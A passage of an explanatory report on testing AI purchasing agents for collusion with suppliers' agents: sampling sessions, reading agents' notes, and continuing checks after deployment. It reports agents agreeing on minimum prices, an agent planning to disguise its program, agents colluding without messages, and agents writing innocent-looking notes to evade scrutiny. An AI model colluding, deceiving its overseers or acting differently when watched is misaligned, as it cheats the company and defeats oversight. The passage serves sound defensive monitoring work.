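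A rate of 1 per cent is also not very reassuring. If a thousand companies each used such an agent for a year, and each agent had two or three relationships of this length, there could be 20 to 30 incidents.

The company could instead spread 300 sessions across the combinations at random. A clean record then puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the average rate, but gives little information about any one combination. If all 210 were equally likely to be chosen, each would have a 24 per cent chance of never being tested, so a group that colluded every time could easily go unnoticed. It makes more sense to test the combinations that the company is most likely to meet and a few that seem most likely to go wrong.

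This arithmetic depends on the sessions being independent, and copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the game project, 18 of them gave a branch of the code the same name. Suppose the company runs 300 sessions as 30 batches of ten, and all ten sessions in a batch have the same prices and wording and turn out alike. It then learns about as much as it would from 30 independent sessions, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. The company therefore learns more by varying the products, prices, order of suppliers and wording of the instructions than by repeating the same session.

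Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages is one of the larger published tests of this kind, with 120 runs per model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. About two runs ended without one, and the true share of such runs could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. Every group consisted of copies of one model, which is true of only seven of the 84 groups of three that seven models can form.

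### What a test can miss

Group size can also change the result. In the game project, agents got a smaller share of their proposed code changes merged into the shared program as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with ten agents would have given too high an estimate of how these models perform in larger groups.

Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work. A high merge rate therefore does not by itself show better coordination. Similarly, a low dispute rate could mean that the purchasing agent accepts whatever price the suppliers ask, so the company should always look at the dispute rate together with the prices paid.

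The company can also spoil its own tests by training the agent on the cases it failed. The score will then improve whether or not the underlying problem has gone away. Anthropic warns that such training makes misalignment harder to detect. The company should therefore keep some tests out of training.

Testing has to continue once the agent is in use, because suppliers' agents will learn and change. The company could begin with small orders and one supplier, and add the others only after reviewing the records. About once a month, it could include a scripted supplier among the real ones and recalculate the adaptation score. It should also compare the suppliers' prices with the outside benchmark, since agents that collude without messages leave no other trace. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A company can't confirm this by tests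 alone, so it has good reason to make its test sessions resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

### Reading the agent's notes

Notes are easy to check and sometimes reveal what a designer wants to know. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to disguise its program described the plan in its written reasoning. If the purchasing agent writes "agreed with B not to go below £1,000", the company can see that something is wrong without using statistics.

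Notes are less reliable as descriptions of other agents, as the poker agents' labels for their opponents showed. But Lin and Hou found a moderate correlation (0.36) between how emphatic a label was and how far that opponent's play differed from the table's average. A strongly worded note may therefore be a fair sign that a supplier is unusual, even if the agent has misjudged in what way, and the company can use such notes to decide which suppliers to examine.

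Lin and Hou also report that an agent's play changed about twice as much around the time it first labelled an opponent as other agents' play did around arbitrary points. This may not show that the notes caused the change. First labels usually appeared within seven hands, so the "before" rates were based on too few hands to keep them from varying widely by chance.

The company can make notes more trustworthy by asking for evidence in a fixed form, such as "B lowered its price after a refusal in 7 of 9 weeks, most recently on 2 November". Anyone can check such a note against the record of quotes, and the harness can do so automatically, which it couldn't do for a note like "B is getting nervous".

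Incriminating notes are much stronger evidence that an agent colluded than clean notes are that it didn't. Agents that match prices through a public board, for example, have no secret agreement to write down. If the company starts to punish incriminating notes, the agent may only learn to write innocent-looking ones. It's safer to use notes to decide which sessions to investigate, and to base any reward on what the agent did.

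### What can be predicted now

Designers who know what the agents gain can often predict the direction in which their behaviour will change. If the purchasing agent's score depends on discounts, suppliers' opening quotes should rise. If the suppliers' agents can communicate privately, they are more likely to agree on prices. If deliveries leave no record, promises about quality will be less reliable. If many copies of one model need the same scarce resource, they will probably all try to claim it at once, as the agents sharing the job system did.

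Even the direction in which agents will adapt is uncertain when the incentive is weak or hard to see, as it was for the GPT-4 sellers told to prefer early profits. Predictions are most reliable when the gain from adapting is large, the agent can see it within a few rounds, and several models have already adapted in the same way.

Rates are much harder to predict. In the experiment with three programming languages, models from a single developer ranged from mostly using force to almost always making a truce. Anthropic found that the ability to make a truce did not simply improve as models became more capable, so a designer can't estimate the next model's rate by extending a trend.

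No one can yet predict when a behaviour will appear, either. Anthropic's sellers had agreed on minimum prices by round 3, but the vegetable suppliers may not do so by the third Monday, because they have other customers and different instructions, and may not have a private channel.

Mixed groups are the largest gap, because most of the experiments used copies of one model and most real markets will mix models. A supplier can also change its agent's model overnight, which leaves the company with a different one of the 210 combinations, perhaps one it never tested. The company could require suppliers to give notice of such a change, and it could then go back to small orders and rerun the scripted tests and a sample of full sessions.
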